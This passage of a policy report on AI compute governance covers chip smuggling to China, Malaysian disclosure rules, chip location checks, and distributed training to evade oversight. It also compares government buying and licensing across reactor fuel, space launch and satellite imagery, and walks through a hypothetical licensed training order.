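The $2 billion figure comes from reports on Megaspeed's purchases. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays the claim that Megaspeed made those chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them. Nvidia says it visited the company's sites and found no evidence of shipments to China. Megaspeed has hired a law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, which could help establish where they are but not who has used them.

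Nobody has published a reliable total for chip diversion. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. Senator Mike Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Those networks may overlap with the prosecuted cases, so adding the figures could count some chips twice.

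Even one large case could matter for frontier training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that an H100 costs $25,000, or about $41,000 with its share of the server. At $41,000 each, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 61,000 H100s, almost twice the number needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The actual number of chips was probably lower because some servers contained the more expensive B200. The buyers would also have needed to connect the chips in one place.

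### Malaysia's disclosure plans

Malaysia hosts many of the data centers that worry US officials, but Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on December 1, 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Malaysia plans to make data-center operators disclose their location, electricity use, number of imported chips and the hyperscalers they serve. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved data-center projects were operating in November. The duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present a broader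 data-center bill in 2027, but US licensing deadlines for existing services fall in February.

Electricity figures can reveal a data center that claims thousands of chips but uses almost no power, though not exactly how many chips it has. The same 44 megawatts could power 32,000 H100s or about 22,400 B200s, and the B200s would provide about 60 percent more computing power. Chips may also be idle or in boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that reliable checks would require physical audits or a way to track each processor. The minister has not said whether operators will have to provide serial numbers or accept inspections.

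Many operators also don't know who uses the machines in their buildings. In colocation, a landlord provides space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. Confidentiality agreements may stop the landlord from naming its tenants, let alone the tenants' customers. A law that requires reports only from the landlord would give officials an incomplete list of users.

Johari said in November that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Within days, he said he had not yet seen documents proving this and that officials would check customs declarations and shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that his government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix as of November 12. But by November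 18 it was investigating, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

### Chip location checks

A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after four milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could then be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away.

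A slow response proves little about a chip's location, because network traffic could have delayed it. Officials therefore need servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. They also need a plan for chips that stop responding. One unresponsive chip may be broken, but a thousand from the same buyer would justify an inspection. Rahman notes that many chips already in use lack the firmware for these checks, so even a perfect system for new chips would leave many older ones unchecked for years.

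Location checks detect physical diversion but not remote use, because a chip in Malaysia returns the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. They would have to work alongside the provider's customer checks.

The Chip Security Act would write some form of tracking into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. A House committee on China says the bill directs the Commerce Department to implement location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that they could count existing business practices as security mechanisms. Both accounts could be right if the bill requires companies to verify location but lets them choose the method. Commerce would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorized movements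 and changes of user.

The bill gained momentum in November 2026. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

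### Training across many sites

Rahman, who works at MIRI, asks whether a developer could avoid oversight by training a large model across many small sites instead of in one large, visible data center.

The paper models this with a simulator based on published experiments. It assumes a strict regime in which anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s must register and officials actively search for hidden sites. The sites have ordinary internet connections, and the developer has up to two years. The last column below shows the size of a well-designed run in one data center that would produce an equally good model.

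| Total operations | Estimated hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

At the largest scale, the developer would need about 4,700 sites and 75,000 chips to train a model that a run one-fifth the size could match. Renting H100s for that smaller run would cost about $40 million at October 2026 neocloud prices. The two costs are not directly comparable because the developer would still own the hardware afterward, but few private organizations would accept such a difference. The threat to lower thresholds is more serious, since many companies could afford $31 million.

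The estimates become less certain as the runs get larger. The biggest published run of the kind Rahman models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman bases several of the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates by a factor of up to 250. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good data. But training methods may improve, which would lower the costs.

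Rahman concludes that registering large sites is not enough. Officials could still detect a training project spread across many small sites through its purchases and staff. The developer would have to buy more chips than for an ordinary run, and install and maintain them in hundreds or thousands of places. Each additional site creates another purchase record and adds people who might reveal the project.

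For this reason, Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The paper rates the first two as highly effective against private groups but less effective against states. It also proposes registering sites by their chips' memory as well as their speed, which would raise the estimated cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Financial investigators could look for unexplained hardware purchases, much as they look for signs of money laundering.

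The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill covers only exports, so Congress would have to extend it to reward people who report unlicensed training runs.

### What a government buyer can see

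An agency that rents computing power has to trace the hardware back to its origin. The agency may sign with a reseller that buys from a cloud company, which rents a building from one firm and gets servers from another. The agency has a contract only with the reseller, the prime contractor, and normally has to enforce its terms through that company.

Federal contracts use flow-down clauses, which the prime contractor must copy into its subcontracts. For example, the Pentagon's requirement to report cyber incidents within 72 hours passes to subcontractors that handle protected defense information, and they must pass it on to their own subcontractors that do. A company that supplies only the building or the chips may never handle such information, so the requirement may not reach it.

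Hardware purchases often fall outside these clauses. Under federal law on commercial buying, an agreement is not a subcontract if it supplies goods that are for many customers and cannot be linked to a particular contract. A hyperscaler typically buys accelerators for its whole business before any agency orders time on them, so the government's terms may never apply to the server maker.

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Agencies can't buy a system that depends on this equipment, and they can't hire a contractor that uses such a system, even in its private business. The standard clause that agencies began using in 2020 extends only the first ban to subcontractors. A Huawei network switch in a training cluster would clearly be a problem, but a Huawei accelerator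 is a harder case because the law does not mention AI chips.

Starting in December 2027, another ban will stop agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT and YMTC make memory, and a server holds many minor chips besides its accelerators, so contractors will have to ask about parts they may never have tracked. The law lets them reasonably rely on their suppliers' certificates and does not require an independent audit, so a prime contractor can comply fully while knowing only what its suppliers told it.

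An agency ordering a large training run could ask for the accelerators' serial numbers, the names of the companies that own the hardware and the building, and notice of any changes. A licensing authority would want the same information, so a provider could prepare it once for both.

### Where checks are practical

| Point in the chain | Number to check | What officials can learn | What they can miss |
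|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, foundries and packaging firms | A handful for the most advanced chips | How many chips exist and who bought them first | Later owners and users |
| Server makers and distributors | More, but still identifiable | Delivery addresses and serial numbers | Resale through front companies |
| Large data centers | Dozens in a country such as Malaysia | Whether the chips are still there | Remote users |
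| Customers renting thousands of chips | Few, because the orders cost millions of dollars | The named customer and the amount of compute | The person behind the customer |
| Resellers, subtenants and small sites | Possibly thousands | Little without a tip or purchase record | Most users and their work |

Few firms make and package advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires these foundries and packaging firms to carry out checks. A registry could record each advanced chip when it is packaged and require a report at each resale. Officials could compare those records with what inspectors find in large data centers. For small sites, they would have to rely mainly on leads from missing chips, unusual purchases and informants.

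Governments could also share more of the data they already have. Under the November rule, BIS receives monthly reports on license-free sales of advanced chips to American-owned buyers in Malaysia, and license applications list many of the other buyers. These records would provide much of the importer list that Malaysia requested, at least for new shipments.

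## Buying and licensing together, and what other industries show

The US government both buys from and licenses several suppliers in at least three other industries: advanced reactor fuel, space launch and satellite imagery. In each, one agency places the orders and another issues the licenses. A training license would create the same arrangement for computing power.

| | Reactor fuel | Launch, Lane 1 | Launch, Lane 2 | Imagery |
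|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Department of Energy | Space Force | Space Force | National Reconnaissance Office |
| Contract form | IDIQ, up to 10 years | IDIQ, 5 years plus a 5-year option | Requirements contracts, 5 years | 5-year base with options to 10 years |
| Suppliers | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Guaranteed minimum | $2 million each | First order of $5 million for newcomers | None, but each company has an expected share of missions | $1.5 billion base for the largest supplier |
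| Ceiling | $2.7 billion | $17 billion | $13.7 billion expected | $3.24 billion for the largest supplier |
| Licensing agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) |
| Licensing time | About 30 months for a new plant in the 2000s | 180-day limit | 180-day limit | 120-day limit |

### Reactor fuel

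High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) contains between 5 and 19.75 percent fissile uranium, more than ordinary reactor fuel. The reactors that TerraPower and X-energy are developing need it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. In October 2024, Russia was the only country making HALEU in commercial volumes, NucNet reported. American companies hesitated to build enrichment plants without customers, and reactor developers could not promise to buy fuel for reactors that did not exist yet. The department resolved this by offering to buy the fuel itself.

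The result was an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract with four companies and a ceiling of $2.7 billion (Edwards 2024). The government guaranteed each company $2 million, according to Power Magazine, so its firm commitment totaled only 0.3 percent of the ceiling. The companies used the money to prepare bids for the much larger production orders.

In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) ordered $900 million of HALEU enrichment from each of two companies, American Centrifuge Operating and General Matter. It also ordered $900 million of ordinary reactor fuel from Orano under a separate contract, which has six holders and a ceiling of $3.4 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *Six companies added to long-term DOE deal to supply domestic uranium*, 2024). The department pays as the companies reach milestones, so a company that stalls does not receive the rest.

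The two ceilings total $6.1 billion, but the department planned to spend $2.7 billion on both fuels, and the January orders used all of that $2.7 billion. All four HALEU companies can still bid for later orders if Congress provides more money.

A company with an order for enriched uranium still needs a license to produce it. The NRC licensed a plant in New Mexico in 2006 after 30 months and one in Ohio in 2007 after 32 months. American Centrifuge Operating, which runs the Ohio site, needed only a license amendment to produce HALEU there on a small scale, and got it in 2021 after about a year. A newcomer needs a full license, so licensing favors established firms even when the buyer wants new ones.

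Delays on the buying side held up production too. The department could not get enough of the special storage cylinders it had promised American Centrifuge Operating, which pushed a delivery target from late 2024 to mid-2025. In 2022, when it could no longer rely on Russian fuel, TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years. The NRC approved TerraPower's construction permit in March 2026, only two months after the department placed its first large HALEU orders, so the reactor could be finished before its fuel is available.

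### Space launch

The Air Force tried to keep two rocket companies in business in the 1990s, but too few commercial customers appeared. GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) reports that the two companies formed a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), in 2006. ULA was the Air Force's only launch provider for a decade. US policy is now to keep at least two launch vehicles available for national security payloads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

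The Space Force divides its current launches into two lanes. Lane 1 is for satellites that can tolerate more risk. New companies can join every year if they have a credible path to a launch within 12 months, but they can't win a launch order until they have flown successfully once. Space Systems Command's *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers* announced that two joined in 2026, bringing the total to seven. GovConWire's *Space Force Raises NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract Ceiling to $17B* reports that the Space Force then raised the Lane 1 contract ceiling from $5.6 billion to $17 billion, although it committed no money in doing so.

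So far, adding contract holders has not spread the work much. SpaceX won the first Lane 1 launch orders in 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it won another round in January 2026, worth $739 million for nine missions.

Lane 2 is for the most demanding missions. The Space Force split its needs into three parts and signed a requirements contract for each, instead of promising all the work to one company. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) gives expected contract values that can be used to estimate what this costs.

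| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.92 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.37 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.39 billion | $341 million |

If SpaceX flew all 54 missions at its average price, the Space Force would pay about $2.3 billion less. This estimate is rough because the missions differ in difficulty and the contracts include other services, but it suggests the Space Force pays up to 20 percent more to avoid depending on one company.

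Even at that price, the government came close to depending on one company in 2026. In February, a booster on ULA's Vulcan rocket malfunctioned for the second time in four flights, and the Space Force stopped using Vulcan for military satellites (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*). Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on the launchpad in May, and Vulcan failed during a commercial mission on November 15 (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). That left SpaceX, which plans to fly its main rocket less often while it develops a larger one.

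Newcomers can't fill such a gap quickly. Novelly cites a market study that found even established rocket makers were typically two to four years late with a new rocket's first launch.

The contracts let the Space Force limit the damage. In October it moved six launches from ULA to SpaceX by trading missions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*. SpaceX took urgent launches, so the satellites did not have to wait for Vulcan. ULA kept its contracts and will get later launches in return once the Space Force clears Vulcan.

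The FAA licenses launches to protect people and property on the ground and in the air, while the Space Force's checks are also meant to ensure that its satellite reaches orbit. That is why ULA could fly Amazon's satellites in November even though the Space Force had not cleared Vulcan to carry its own.

By law, the FAA must decide within 180 days of accepting an application, and it reported in 2025 that it took 93 days on average. The count excludes discussions before an application is accepted, much like the NRC's 18-month clock. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee complained that this earlier stage can take years, according to Defense Daily's *Wittman and Graves Prod FAA to Rectify 'Extensive Delays'*. The workload is also growing. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* counts a record 204 authorized operations in fiscal year 2025 and projects up to 507 in 2036.

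### Satellite imagery

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, also buys pictures from private companies. In 2022 it signed contracts of up to ten years with Maxar, Planet and BlackSky. Maxar's was worth up to $3.24 billion, including a base of $1.5 billion over the first five years.

An earlier program lost its competition because of a budget cut. In 2010 the government gave two companies, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye, contracts worth up to $7.3 billion. When the government cut its spending two years later, GeoEye lost much of its expected income, and DigitalGlobe bought the company in 2013. A supplier that depends on one government customer may not survive a cut, so a multiple-award contract can unintentionally become a single-supplier one.

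NOAA licenses the satellites and can limit what a company collects or sells. Until 2014, companies could not sell most customers pictures with details finer than 50 centimeters, although their satellites could take them and the US government could buy them. American companies lost business because of limits like this once foreign competitors could offer similar pictures. Since 2020, NOAA has placed the fewest conditions on satellites that take pictures similar to those customers can already get from foreign sources.

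NOAA's licenses also let the government order companies to stop taking pictures of an area during a crisis. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the government instead bought exclusive rights to all pictures of the country taken by Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, reportedly for about $1.9 million a month. The purchase kept the pictures from everyone else without a public order that news organizations could have challenged in court.

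### When the buyer is also the regulator

A government that needs a product has a reason to approve it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics argued that it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Separate agencies reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the same President and Congress oversee both. In 2024, the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for alleged license violations, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called for the head of the agency to resign. The proposed fine was about 0.01 percent of the value of the Lane 2 contract that SpaceX won the next year. Suspending SpaceX's license would also have grounded most of the government's own launches, so the threat would have been hard to carry out.

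The conflict could be sharper for AI because another agency may want the same ability that a regulator fears. A regulator might suspend a training run because the model could break into foreign computer networks, and the Pentagon might order one for the same reason.

Congress would have to decide whether the government's own training runs need a license. Federal law doesn't require an FAA license for launches the government carries out for itself, and the Energy Department runs most of its own nuclear sites without NRC licenses. A similar exemption for AI would leave some of the most dangerous models unlicensed. If an independent commission issued the licenses, Congress could let the President override it for national security, but only in writing and with notice to the congressional committees that oversee the commission.

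### What carries over to computing power

HALEU is scarce and has few buyers, so a government order can decide whether a plant gets built. Companies that make accelerators sell millions of them to private customers and don't need government orders. The $900 million that the Energy Department committed to each enricher equals about 0.12 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta combined planned to invest in 2026. An order of that size would pay for a few large training runs but would not change how the industry trains its models.

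Buying a product to keep it from others would not work well either. Exclusive use of 32,500 H100s would cost about $64 million a month at October 2026 neocloud prices, more than 30 times what the government reportedly paid for pictures of Afghanistan. The developer the government wanted to stop could also look for chips elsewhere. Only a license or a ban can restrain a company willing to outbid the government.

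Several lessons depend less on scarcity. One is that a project that needs both permits and orders can proceed only as fast as the slowest of them. A developer with a training license but no chips is in much the same position as TerraPower with a permit but no fuel.

Several suppliers may also share one weakness. ULA and Blue Origin both offer alternatives to SpaceX, but ULA's Vulcan uses the same Blue Origin engines as New Glenn. According to ULA's early findings, the November failure came from the fuel supply, not the engines. If the engines had been at fault, the Space Force could have lost the use of both rockets at once. Similarly, the four holders of the Pentagon's cloud contract rent out many of the same Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Adding a fifth provider would do little to protect against an interruption there.

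Trading work between suppliers could be easier for computing than for launches. A satellite has to be fitted to a particular rocket, but a developer can copy a checkpoint to another provider that has the same chips. The difficulty is finding 32,500 of those chips available at short notice.

### Ways to join the tools

#### A license as a condition of bidding

An agency could let only licensed data centers compete for large training orders. Buyers would then spend less time checking security, and providers would have a reason to apply for licenses early. But if a company needed the license before it could join the contract, newcomers would have to pay for the application with no prospect of work. If it needed the license only when the training run began, the agency might pay for chips that nobody was allowed to use.

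Lane 1 offers a compromise in which a compute provider could join the contract with a credible plan, receive a small first order to prepare its security case, and compete for training orders once it had its license. The agency could not create the license itself, and until Congress does, a contract can require only existing approvals, such as FedRAMP, or tests that the agency designs.

#### Trying out a standard by contract

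The government can use contract terms to test whether a rule works before Congress applies it to everyone. The Space Force has four levels of checks for Lane 1 launches, and the buyer chooses one based on the satellite's value. Officials review only public safety at the lowest level, while at the highest they examine the company's data and independently test the parts that worry them.

An agency could do something similar with a few training orders. It might require only a log of the operations used for a small run, add tests on checkpoints for a larger one, and place inspectors at the data center for the largest. After several runs, officials would know how many days the tests took, how often they raised false alarms, and whether providers' logs matched developers' logs. Congress could use these results to write license conditions.

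Such a trial would cover only companies that wanted the work. They would probably be more cooperative than the average developer, so the results could make a rule look easier to enforce than it is.

#### Leasing federal land

The government owns sites with the large supply of electricity that data centers need. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Energy and Defense Departments to lease federal land for AI data centers. Companies that built there would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but kept the plan to use federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Paducah, Kentucky, where General Matter had arranged to redevelop an old uranium enrichment plant, according to ASME's *Energy Department Launches $2.7 Billion Push to Rebuild U.S. Uranium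 Enrichment*.

A lease of government land can bind a provider in its work for every customer at the site for decades, while an order for computing time binds it only in its work for the government. A provider with 32,500 H100s at the site would have about $1.3 billion of equipment there, at $41,000 per chip including its server, so it would have good reason to keep to the lease. The government would be unlikely to evict a provider with that much invested, so the lease would also need smaller penalties.

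Launch sites show how such leases work. According to GAO, eight private companies lease or use under license more than a dozen launch complexes at Cape Canaveral and the neighboring Kennedy Space Center. The companies usually pay for their own pads, while the government pays for the surrounding roads, power and security. Commercial launches at federal sites have more than quadrupled since 2021, and repair crews now fix roads at Cape Canaveral every month instead of every quarter. Until December 2023, the Space Force had no authority to charge the companies for a share of such general costs. An agency that leases land for data centers could avoid this problem by including those charges in the lease from the start.

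The ranges also deal with dangers that nobody can measure well. Several new rockets burn methane, and engineers do not yet have formulas for how large an explosion could be, so operators have to clear a wide area. An AI lease could likewise start with strict limits on who may enter the site or copy a model, limits that loosen as tests improve. A company that disliked those limits could still build on private land.

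#### An allied public-private partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would combine buying and licensing on a much larger scale. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes making access to advanced chips depend on regulation. A company that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country without an approved system of regulation could not import them.

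He then proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would train frontier models together. Members might have to join the agreement on chips.

The partnership would start with one pilot project. Because other customers would already have ordered the current chips, its members would commit in advance to buying the next generation. They would build a cluster in the United States, train a model under strict security, and give licensed companies or agencies in the member countries access to it. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. If the pilot worked, members would pay for a larger cluster, probably every one to two years.

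In the last stages, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a set period. Private developers would not face a formal ban, but they would have to join the partnership or train smaller models on older chips.

Belfield thinks an allied project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a company or a single country, but he ranks it as the least feasible of the three. His closest model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs in return for different levels of access. That program is notorious for delays and overruns.

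Belfield's plan has become harder to carry out since he wrote it in 2024, because the partnership would now have to outbid companies that planned to invest $725 billion in one year, or governments would have to order chipmakers to serve it first. The plan would also combine the buyer, the developer and much of the regulator in one organization. Belfield acknowledges that it might reduce about four frontier projects to one, and wants Congress and the courts to oversee the partnership. An outside inspector would still need the power to stop the partnership's training runs.

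### One training order, step by step

Suppose Congress has created an independent commission that licenses data centers and training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Energy Department wants a model that finds flaws in power-grid software. It hires a private developer and needs 32,500 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, or $2.14 million a day. Four licensed providers hold places on its IDIQ contract. The department plans 90 days of training plus three two-day pauses for tests, so it reserves 96 days for about $205 million.

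| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 180 days before the start | The department asks all four providers for offers and pays each $2 million to prepare one |
| 120 days before | It chooses a provider, and the developer applies for a training license |
| 60 days before | The commission grants the license |
| 0 | The cluster passes its acceptance test and training begins |
| 23, 47 and 72 | The commission's testers examine checkpoints |
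| 74 | The commission suspends the run |
| 84 | The commission decides after a hearing |
| 106 | Training ends, if the commission lets it resume |

The early start leaves time for a losing provider to protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide. A timely protest normally stops work on the order. If the department had already started paying for the chips, 100 idle days would cost $214 million, more than the training run itself. The department therefore sets a start date after the longest possible protest would end. It also makes the order conditional on the license, so it can cancel without a penalty if the commission refuses.

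**Monitoring.** By the first checkpoint, the provider has logged 17.6 million chip-hours, which should equal 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. Suppose the developer's log shows only 2 × 10^25. The inspector can see this gap only by comparing the two logs. The chips may have run at 32 percent of peak speed, or someone may have used a fifth of the capacity for another job. To find out which, the inspector compares both logs with the site's power use and network records.

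**Suspension.** At the third checkpoint, testers find that the model can write working attacks on equipment that many utilities still use. The commission tells the developer to stop and the provider to cut off access and lock away the checkpoints. The order needs a clause protecting the provider from breach of contract when it obeys the commission. Otherwise, the provider would have to violate either its license or its contract with the developer.

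The department may want the run to continue. It asked for a model that finds flaws, and this one does, and by then it has spent about $157 million on computing. But the commission does not answer to the department, so department officials have to argue their case at the hearing like anyone else.

The idle chips cost $21 million over the ten days, and the department pays because the provider did nothing wrong. If the provider's poor security had caused the suspension, the order could make the provider pay instead, and the department could swap that provider's work with another's, as the Space Force did with ULA's launches.

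Suppose the commission lets training resume on condition that fewer people have access to the parameters and that the developer warns the affected utilities before release. The department uses an option in the order to keep the chips for ten more days. The run ends on day 106 and costs about $227 million, 18 percent more than 90 uninterrupted days would have.

If the commission ends the run instead, the department still has 12 days of paid chip time, worth about $26 million. It could use that time for grid simulations or other work that needs no training license, if the order allows a change of use.
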